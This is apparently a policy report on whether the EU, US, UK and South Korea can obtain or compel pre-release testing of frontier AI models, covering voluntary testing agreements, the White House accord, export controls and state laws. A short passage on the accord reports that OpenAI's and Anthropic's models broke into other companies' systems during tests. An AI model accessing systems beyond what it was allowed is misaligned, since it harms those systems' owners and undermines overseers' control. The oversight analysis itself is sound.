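A withdrawal can still help, because most people use whatever is easy to find, and a model that disappears from the main repositories will gain fewer new users. Even a heavily compressed copy of Kimi K3 is far too big for an office computer, so most European firms that use K3 probably rent it from a cloud company. If that company has data centres in Europe, regulators can reach its premises and assets. They lose this option with a small model, which can run on a laptop without a cloud company.

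Refusal also matters less for an open-weight model, since officials can download it without asking. They would still need the developer for its internal test results, but threatening to withdraw the model would give them little leverage because copies are already in circulation.

### Is access to the European market enough?

The optimistic argument is that few companies can afford to give up Europe. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and Huxiu counts this single market as one of Europe's two remaining strengths in AI, the other being the power to set standards that others follow. On this view, the Commission rarely needs to collect a fine abroad, because developers will comply to keep selling in the EU.

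South Korea's experience with DeepSeek supports this, though its market is far smaller. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there on the recommendation of the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. The regulator was investigating under Korea's Personal Information Protection Act. The app returned in late April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy for Korean users. At the end of June, The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek* (2025) still listed South Korea among the countries taking action.

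The company that told Italy its law did not apply was willing to make changes for Korea a few weeks later. Perhaps it valued Korean users more, or perhaps it had hired lawyers by then. A recommendation that left room for a return may also have worked better than an outright ban. This is a single case, however, and rewriting a privacy policy is easy. Giving foreign officials employee-level access to a company's best model would reveal far more of its secrets, and Chinese law may limit what a developer can hand over.

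The pessimistic argument is that the threat of losing market access works only on companies that make money in the market. If the developer with €4 million a year in European sales ignores the Commission, it can realistically lose no more than those sales and a few unpaid customer invoices, however large the fine on paper. It will refuse if it thinks it would lose more by letting inspectors in, for instance because a leak of its weights would wipe out its lead over a rival. A developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe has even less reason to comply.

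Shutting a model out would also have downsides for Europe. Huxiu reports that an Estonian company, Floxy, cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3. It also says European firms became more interested in Chinese open-weight models after June 2026, when US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline worldwide. Firms liked that no foreign supplier could switch off a model running on their own hardware, though the EU can't switch it off either.

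Market access gives the EU strong leverage over Alibaba, Meta and other companies with large European businesses, but it seems to give less over the companies that worry regulators most. When regulators pressed DeepSeek, it quickly left the Italian market and has so far refused to comply in Germany. It is hard to judge how Moonshot and Zhipu would respond because their European revenue is unknown.

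An unpaid fine could still hurt the developer over time. Opening a European office or buying a European company later would be risky. Zhipu, whose shares trade in Hong Kong, might have to disclose a large fine to its investors. These effects matter to an ambitious company, but they would take years to add up, and a model can be out of date within months.

### Pressure from Washington

The EU can collect fines from American developers, but it may hesitate to try. In July 2026 it fined Google almost $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms, and President Trump responded by threatening the EU with substantial tariffs, according to iXBT's *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google*. The Commission's new powers over AI models took effect the following month. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the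 microscope* notes that they could worsen already tense relations with the United States.

A US tariff threat gives the Commission a reason not to punish an American developer, because a tariff could hit European carmakers and winemakers who have nothing to do with AI. The most the Commission could gain from punishing the developer is the fine and perhaps some cooperation. Member states with large exports to the United States would have good reason to ask the Commission to settle quietly.

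There is no public evidence that this has happened under the AI Act. The Commission sent its first requests for information within weeks of the tariff threat and has followed up since. OpenAI and Google said they would keep cooperating with the Commission. In January 2026, the Commission had also opened a formal investigation into the social network X, xAI's sister business, over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok. That case falls under the Digital Services Act, so the Commission has another way to put pressure on X if it needs one.

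But a letter asking questions is much less provocative than a fine or a sales ban. The real test would come if Meta or xAI refused to give inspectors access to a model and the Commission had to decide whether to punish a company whose government was threatening to retaliate. China could retaliate too, although it is unknown whether Beijing has threatened to do so over the AI Act.

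## Which developers have agreed to testing by the US and UK institutes?

The US and UK testing institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, have both tested unreleased models. The EU AI Office is not known to have done so. Neither institute can fine a developer for refusing testing, so both rely on voluntary agreements. Of the seven developers followed here, only xAI is known to have signed one, with CAISI in May 2026. Meta said in June 2026 that it hoped to sign soon, but it is not known whether it did.

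### What a voluntary agreement contains

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. They are memoranda of understanding, which governments often use for cooperation that neither side expects to enforce in court. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, said in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would receive major new models before and after public release, do joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements. The White House had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from 16 companies, but FedScoop notes that the new agreements went further because they allowed the government to review the models themselves.

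The institute has published announcements about its agreements, but apparently not the agreements themselves. The table combines the 2024 announcement with NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), which covers three more companies.

| Term | What is public | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Access before and after release | Any minimum testing period |
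| Safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed | Whether an agreement ever requires this |
| Confidentiality | CAISI can test in classified environments, and staff from other agencies can take part | Who may see the results, and what they may do with them |
| Publication | Nothing | Whether a developer can block or edit a report |
| Leaving | Nothing | Notice period, and what happens to models already supplied |

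The word "frequently" suggests that developers decide case by case whether to supply a version with fewer safeguards. A government can't make such a version itself if the model is closed. Classified testing lets officials who know secret details of how a weapon works check whether a model's answers are right without typing those details into a company's servers.

The missing exit terms probably matter less than they seem to, because CAISI has no known penalty for a developer that stops sending models or sends them the day before launch, whatever notice period it agreed to. The government can also reopen the terms. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

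### Who has signed with CAISI

| Developer | Date of CAISI's announcement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 29, 2024 |
| Anthropic | August 29, 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | May 5, 2026 |
| Microsoft | May 5, 2026 |
| xAI | May 5, 2026 |

According to NIST's announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement doesn't list the evaluations by company, so it is unknown how many, if any, were of xAI's models before the company signed.

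Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier lab was now taking part. That is true only if Meta doesn't count as one.

Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its reports on models. Removing the web page doesn't by itself cancel the agreements, and the testing seems to have continued. Herald Business, relaying a New York Times report from June, says that all five companies had submitted their latest models to CAISI. So xAI has supplied a model as well as signing an agreement, but CAISI's findings are not public.

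### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a second voluntary route (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

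In the same 60 days, officials had to design a framework with AI developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The aim is for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get hold of it.

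The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would comply. One that offered all 30 would give testers 20 to 22 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. An earlier draft, which the White House rejected in May, allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm.

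The order covers only hacking ability, while CAISI also tests for biological and chemical weapons risks. A model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent advice on making a pathogen would therefore not be a covered model. The order doesn't name CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department, through NIST, only a consulting role. OpenAI later asked the administration to put Commerce's AI safety specialists at the centre of any cybersecurity testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). OpenAI already worked with those specialists, so it had an interest in who did the testing.

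The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Developers may still feel some pressure to take part. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether the government could use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. The worry is reasonable because the same government had other ways to delay a release. Transformer reports that the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

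### The talks on release standards

At the start of July, the US government was still negotiating voluntary standards with AI companies. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines for releasing advanced models and clarify who could use them in the United States and abroad. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, cites the Financial Times for this and says an announcement was possible within a week.

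The White House said in early August that it had finalised the framework and would discuss it with companies on August 4 (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It is therefore unknown whether the framework includes the standards discussed in July, or which developers have joined.

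The order refers to "AI developers" without limiting the term to American ones, so in theory Mistral or Moonshot could volunteer, but Khaleej Times describes the tests as measuring the most advanced American models. A Chinese company would have to hand over an unreleased model to a process in which the NSA decides what counts as dangerous, and it seems unlikely that either the US or the Chinese government would welcome that.

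### Did Meta sign?

In June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer outside CAISI's testing scheme, according to Herald Business. The New York Times had reported, citing anonymous sources, that officials were pushing Meta to sign a testing agreement and had exchanged confidential emails with the company. Meta had launched a new model, Muse Spark, in April.

The pressure became public on June 24, when Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House had called on Meta to submit its models for review. Meta said it hoped to sign the agreement soon but was still discussing the details with officials. It is unknown which details were delaying the agreement.

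Meta stayed in contact with the administration after that. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the White House had invited the company to the August 4 meeting on voluntary tests. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the White House's AI accord in September, and company representatives met officials in December to discuss how to carry it out. But none of these is an agreement with CAISI, and the invitation isn't evidence that Meta has handed over a model.

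As of early December 2026, neither Meta nor CAISI is known to have announced an agreement. More than five months have passed since one was expected "soon", which suggests that the talks stalled or that both sides came to prefer the new framework. But CAISI would not necessarily have announced a signed agreement, since the Commerce Department had already removed its page about the others. Meta could also have submitted a model without signing anything.

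Officials pressed Meta by email and in the news. Meta had good reasons to respond because of its interests in Washington, but by the end of June officials are known to have received only an expression of hope. A developer with no American office or customers would have had much less reason to reply.

### What the White House accord adds

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, work with an independent external auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

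The companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with officials on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
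| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The controls are supposed to monitor, among other things, whether models access computer systems in unexpected ways. This check is sensible after a summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems during tests. An auditor with access to a company's staff and records might also find problems that CAISI would miss by testing only the model.

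But the company hires the auditor, and the reports go to a committee of the company's board. The published terms give no government agency a right to test a model, see an auditor's report or delay a release. A company could complete every step in the table without CAISI testing its models. A government that wants its own evidence still needs a separate agreement, however good the auditors are.

The accord covers Meta, which signed it and which CAISI's testing may not cover. It doesn't cover Mistral or any of the four Chinese developers. Rugaber and colleagues report that the text leaves open turning its steps into law "over time". Until that happens, a signatory that changes its mind faces little more than embarrassment.

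### UK AISI and the Bletchley promise

Britain tried to get voluntary access before the United States did. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and leading AI companies would work together to test new models before release. The companies in the session on safety testing included Meta, Mistral, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. The summit's statement on testing was not legally binding, and it did not specify how much access each company would give or for how long.

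Within months, people disagreed about whether the companies had kept their word. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given the British institute pre-release access to their next models, and that Google DeepMind had given it some form of access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Two years later, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement with the American institute.

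Clegg had a point about duplication, since a company that gives ten governments a week each of pre-release access must either delay its launch or let ten outside teams into its systems at once. The American and British institutes partly addressed this in April 2024 by signing a partnership that allowed them to test models together. The dispute also shows the trouble with a vague promise, because Sunak could say that he had secured access while a company could say that it had never agreed to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

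The institute did get access to some models soon afterwards. Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's launch in June 2024, according to MeriTalk, and the institute tested it and shared the results. By 2026 UK AISI was regularly testing the leading American models. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable all list vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, because developers choose what to publish and CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

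Microsoft announced agreements with UK AISI and CAISI at the same time in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The British government also signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in July 2025, which covers cooperation with UK AISI and is, by its own terms, voluntary and not legally binding. It is unknown what terms, if any, Microsoft's UK agreement includes on notice, publication or withdrawal, and whether UK AISI has unpublished agreements with other developers.

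### Where the seven developers stand

| Developer | Agreement with CAISI | Agreement with UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Signed, May 2026 | Unknown; took part in the Bletchley testing session |
| Meta | In talks in June 2026; unknown whether it signed | Unknown; took part in the Bletchley testing session |
| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown; took part in the Bletchley testing session |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown |
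| Alibaba | Unknown | Unknown |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zhipu | Unknown | Unknown |

"Unknown" here doesn't mean a developer has refused. Mistral could have given UK AISI a model without either side mentioning it, and it took part in the Bletchley session, which shows it was at least willing to discuss testing with governments.

Zhipu has stronger ties to international safety efforts than the other Chinese developers here. It was the only one of the four to be an original signatory of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. Meta, Mistral and xAI also signed. The commitments include testing models for severe risks and publishing a plan to manage those risks. UK AISI or CAISI could cite them when asking Zhipu for a model, but they don't entitle either institute to one.

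An agreement between a Chinese developer and CAISI seems unlikely for political reasons. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements are partly meant to help the US government understand "the state of international AI competition". Transformer lists testing foreign models as a separate task from managing CAISI's voluntary agreements. A Chinese company would be giving its best unreleased model to an agency whose job includes measuring how far the company is behind its US competitors. UK AISI might seem less threatening, but it shares research and testing with CAISI, as a Chinese developer would presumably know.

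### The case for voluntary access

The best argument for voluntary agreements is that they have produced tests. CAISI completed its 40 or so evaluations without waiting for Congress, and before the EU's enforcement powers over AI models had taken effect. Agreements are also easier to change than a regulation that took years to negotiate, and NIST says CAISI's are flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI.

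Voluntary access can also give evaluators more than a legal demand would, at least before release. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can inspect a model that isn't on the market yet, but a developer can voluntarily send one to CAISI. It can also supply a version without safeguards and have its engineers explain odd results. A company complying under threat of a fine may do only what the decision requires, and will probably have its lawyers review every email before sending it.

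These testing agreements depend on trust, and the companies benefit from them. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in a release quoted by Fox Business that testing helps build confidence in AI systems and keep companies ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks. A government evaluator may know about threats that a company doesn't, and the company can fix a vulnerability before criminals find it. If every finding could lead to a penalty, developers would have a reason to share less.

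UK AISI shows that an institute can gain access to models through expertise alone. Britain has less power over OpenAI and Anthropic than the United States does, yet both companies let UK AISI test their models and publish some of its findings. Good testers may persuade a hesitant developer more easily than a politician can. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI's funding was about $15 million this year, so UK AISI's would be a little under $90 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

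### The case against

The main objection to a voluntary scheme is that it misses developers who decline. Declining doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but a company that expects an embarrassing result has more reason to decline than one that expects to do well, so the models governments test could be safer on average than the ones they don't. The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed early, and their models later caused some of the best-known incidents of 2026, so signing doesn't guarantee that a developer's models are safe.

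Nationality seems to predict participation better than risk does. All five companies known to have signed agreements with CAISI are American or American-owned. Washington already has the most influence over these companies, through contracts, export rules and the threat of future laws. Voluntary agreements therefore seem to work best where a government might not have needed them.

A developer that takes part can ignore what the testers find. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the government took it offline, but the results apparently had little influence on that decision. The administration also removed the institute's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. A law setting out CAISI's role would give it some protection from such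 interference. Congress was discussing bills in mid-2026 that would do this, though a permanent institute could still lack the power to demand a model.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the agreements work, because neither their terms nor most of the results are public. If CAISI found that a model could help attack a water system and the developer released it unchanged, the public might never learn of it. Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed report on how to misuse a model would help attackers. But CAISI could safely publish the dates of each test, the level of access it had and whether the developer fixed the problems.

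For companies that sign testing agreements, voluntary access is probably the better way to learn about an unreleased model, and a government would be foolish to give it up for a legal power it hasn't tried to use. Voluntary access provides nothing for companies that don't sign, and further requests are unlikely to change that. The US government could offer Meta goodwill in return for signing, but it has little to offer DeepSeek that would make it worth the risk of showing an American agency its next model.

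## Can the United States, the United Kingdom or South Korea compel access to a model?

No law now in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or South Korea clearly lets officials test a model against its developer's wishes. Several laws let them demand documents or block a model's distribution. One American law might also authorize a test, if a president were willing to defend that interpretation in court.

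| Power | Whom it binds | Used on AI? | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act, section 705 | Anyone, but in practice those with a US presence | Yes, under the 2023 executive order | Documents; a test is arguable |
| US export controls | Mainly American developers | Yes, in June 2026 | A ban, which officials can trade for cooperation |
| US foreign-adversary technology rules | Suppliers tied to China, Russia and a few other states | No public decision against an AI model | A ban |
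| California and New York frontier AI laws | Developers of very large models | California since January 2026; New York from January 2027 | Documents |
| UK law | Nobody, as regards UK AISI | No | Nothing |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies whose AI affects Korean users | In force since January 2026; no known investigation of a model | Documents |

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president direct private industry for national defense. Under Section 705, the president can use subpoenas or regulations to demand information and reports from "any person", take sworn testimony, and inspect records, premises and property. The demand must help to administer the Act, but that includes studying whether American industry can support the national defense. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

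President Biden applied this power to AI in October 2023. Section 4.2 of his executive order relied on the Act to impose testing and reporting requirements, as the Mercatus Center notes. Companies building especially large models had to tell the government about their training, cybersecurity protections and safety test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). For most models the threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the figure at which EU law presumes systemic risk. The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun compelling developers to report. The Commerce Department later proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalised it.

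Under the order, officials received the results of tests that companies had run on their own models, but not the models themselves. A developer that had never tested whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent had no result to send.

Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to mobilise factories, not to regulate software. The government answered that officials can't judge what American industry could contribute to national defense without knowing what its most powerful AI systems can do. That seems a fair reading for an occasional survey, but it is a weaker defense of a permanent reporting duty, which looks more like ordinary regulation. No court settled the matter before President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, as Counsel Stack records. He called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome, according to CIO Dive.

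The revocation ended the reporting duty but left section 705 in force, so a president could make a new demand without asking Congress. That demand could in principle go further than Biden's and require inspection of the model itself, because model weights are a company's property and inspecting a computer program arguably includes running it. A developer would reply that Congress meant inspections of things like ledgers and warehouses. No president is known to have claimed this power over an AI model.

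Title I of the Act may give the government another way to test a model. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the president can use Title I to require companies to accept federal contracts for services and put them ahead of other work. The government could order an account on a developer's model with the safeguards removed. But Commerce's regulations let a company reject an order for a service it doesn't perform, and few developers sell versions of their models without safeguards.

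A section 705 subpoena can easily reach both Meta and xAI. A federal court can enforce one wherever the recipient lives, is found or does business, so it could also work against a foreign developer with American operations, such as Alibaba. American officials would have the same difficulty as the AI Office with a Chinese developer that has no office or business in the United States.

The Defense Production Act needs regular renewal. Congress extended it in December 2025 until September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the next stopgap law, moved the date to December 11. Trump signed the stopgap on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), and The Trucker's *Surface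 transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities it extends. The Act is therefore almost certainly still in force in early December, with only days left before it expires.

It is unknown whether Congress has agreed on another extension. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill would also confine the Title I powers to declared emergencies, which would make it harder for the government to order access to a model through a contract.

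If the Act lapses, the status of section 705 becomes unclear. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions that never expire, and section 705 is not among them. Yet the section's own wording preserves the power to investigate for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect. A developer that received a subpoena during those two years could question whether the government still had anything to administer under the Act.

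The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has its own power to demand documents and special reports from companies, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta and xAI, to report on how their chatbots affect children. The US government has therefore already formally ordered two of the seven developers followed here to answer questions about AI, although on a subject far from cyberattacks or pathogens.

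### Export controls and the Fable 5 shutdown

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, with possible civil and criminal penalties for disobeying, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

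Anthropic said it had no technical way to block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, which the letter had not ordered. Its other models stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

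Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that particular exports need a licence. Commerce doesn't have to publish a general rule first. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, whose section 4817(b)(1) lets Commerce temporarily restrict emerging or foundational technologies that national security depends on.
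- The Export Administration Regulations, whose section 744.22(b) lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds exist in law, but Commerce stretched them in several ways. Its earlier rules covered model weights, and it had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. It also treated the use of a model through an API as an export, although it had advised companies in published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought Commerce lacked it. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, so it is an odd basis for a licence requirement that covers all foreigners.

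An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from much of the court review that applies to agency action, which makes the case harder to win. The outcome is unknown. Commerce later withdrew the restrictions, so the court may never reach the main question.

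The letter gave officials no right to test anything, but Anthropic wanted its products back on sale and started talking to the government at once. Its technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. By June 30 Commerce had lifted the restrictions on both models after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

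The voluntary testing order, signed ten days before the letter to Anthropic, had disclaimed mandatory licensing, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes. Commerce then imposed a licence under an older law, and a voluntary preview must have looked attractive to other developers by comparison. On June 26 another company, presumably OpenAI, announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners.

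This is a crude way to learn about models. The Brennan Center notes that Commerce acted before the order's classified testing process could have been in place, apparently on a tip from another company that people could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the problem a "narrow potential jailbreak" and said the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, but a government that takes a product away from hundreds of millions of people should be able to explain in some detail what is wrong with it. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the decision.

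Export controls give the US government much less leverage over foreign developers. The regulations cover items in the United States, items of American origin and some foreign products made with American technology. Moonshot doesn't need an American licence to offer a model it trained in Beijing to a customer in Brazil, unless a rule on American content applies. The regulations also exclude most freely available software, so they are poorly suited to controlling open weights.

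The United States controls exports of advanced American chips, which Chinese developers want. In theory, the Commerce Department could license a sale on condition that the buyer let American officials test its models. There is no public record of such a condition, and the Chinese government would have to tolerate it. Even the department's routine checks on how Chinese buyers use exported hardware depend on the Chinese government's cooperation.

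The department has generally withheld chips as a punishment instead. In January 2025 it put Zhipu on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell the company most American technology. Officials now have less to threaten Zhipu with, though they could still offer to take it off the list in return for access to its models.

### Why the rules on foreign adversaries exclude Chinese developers

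Commerce also has a power designed for companies like DeepSeek. An executive order of May 2019 and the regulations that followed let it investigate transactions in information and communications technology from "foreign adversaries", which include China, Russia and Iran. If it finds an undue or unacceptable risk to the United States, it can ban the transactions or allow them with conditions.

These rules cover technology from anyone subject to an adversary's jurisdiction, which includes all four Chinese developers. They cover Meta, xAI and Mistral only if those companies supply something a Chinese company developed.

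Under these rules, Commerce mainly investigates who controls the supplier and what an adversary's government could make it do. Commerce could decide that DeepSeek is a threat because the Chinese government can order it to hand over Americans' data, without testing whether its model can write code for a cyberattack. Even a perfect safety score would not help DeepSeek much, because it would still be a Chinese company.

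In June 2024, for example, the US Department of Commerce banned Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky had offered to let an independent party verify that its products were secure, but Commerce decided that no such measure would be enough, because an inspector who approves the current software can't guarantee that later updates will be safe.

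That reasoning is sound for antivirus software, which updates itself constantly and has deep access to a computer. It makes less sense for downloaded weights, which stay the same unless the user changes them. Commerce could therefore treat DeepSeek's app and its open-weight models differently, but it has not announced a decision on either. Several federal bodies barred DeepSeek from staff devices in 2025 using their ordinary control over their own equipment.

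The Commerce Department can demand documents during an investigation. A developer in Hangzhou might not answer, but American companies that host or use Chinese models would have to. An American cloud company could tell officials how many customers run Kimi K3 and what they use it for, but not how Moonshot trained the model or what Moonshot found in its own tests.

Courts could also block a ban on freely available model weights. The underlying law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, doesn't let the president restrict the import of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A developer or an American user could argue that a published file of numbers is informational material too. Commerce would presumably answer that a model is a working tool. That argument has some force for weights running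 inside a power company's control system, but less for a file that a student downloads to study.

### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. If a developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments, and disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators. These large developers also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

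The summaries of internal risks are unusual because they can cover a model the public has never seen, but the company writes them itself. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, but the law gives no state official the right to run the model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to produce documents, as California's law does. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. It has the same $500 million revenue threshold, applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

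Illinois also has a frontier AI law, but it is unknown what thresholds it uses or whether it gives officials any power to test models.

A foreign developer can fall under the California and New York laws, since neither has an exemption for companies based abroad. The compute threshold is the bigger obstacle. The number of training tokens a model needs to reach 10^26 is:

tokens = 10^26 ÷ (6 × active parameters)

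If Kimi K3 has about 154 billion active parameters, the estimate used earlier for the EU threshold, it would have to be trained on about 108 trillion tokens to reach California's and New York's thresholds. With fewer active parameters, it would need even more. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion. K3 is therefore probably above the EU's threshold but probably well below the two states' thresholds, though both estimates depend on assumptions about its design.

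| Developer | Revenue above $500 million? | Model above 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Unknown for its newest models |
| xAI | Yes, counting affiliates such as SpaceX | Probably |
| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Not DeepSeek-V3; unknown for newer models |
| Alibaba | Yes | Unknown |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Probably not Kimi K3 |
| Zhipu | Unknown | Unknown |

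Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, so if it trained Qwen4-Max with more than 10^26 operations and offers it to Californians, it should be publishing a safety plan. To enforce this, the state attorney general would have to prove how much compute Alibaba used, and Alibaba holds those records.

These laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. It is unknown whether the department has sued over either law.

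### Two bills in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. No current American law establishes such a programme. The tests would include classified testing and attempts by expert attackers to break a model's safeguards.

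Taking part would be compulsory. On request, a developer would have to give the department what it needed for the tests, which could include the model's code, training data, weights and architecture details. A developer that did not comply could not release its system in the United States. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day and, unlike the EU's fines for models, would keep growing for as long as the developer refused.

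The bill defines deployment to include an open-source release, and it covers foreign commerce. A Chinese developer that published a large enough model for Americans to download would therefore have to submit it for testing. If it refused, the government could only impose a ban and a penalty that would go unpaid, much like the EU. The bill would most affect Meta and other American developers, because they cannot avoid American courts.

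Hawley was still urging Congress to pass the bill in June 2026. When Trump signed his executive order on voluntary cyber reviews, Hawley supported it but said, "I would go farther", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill.

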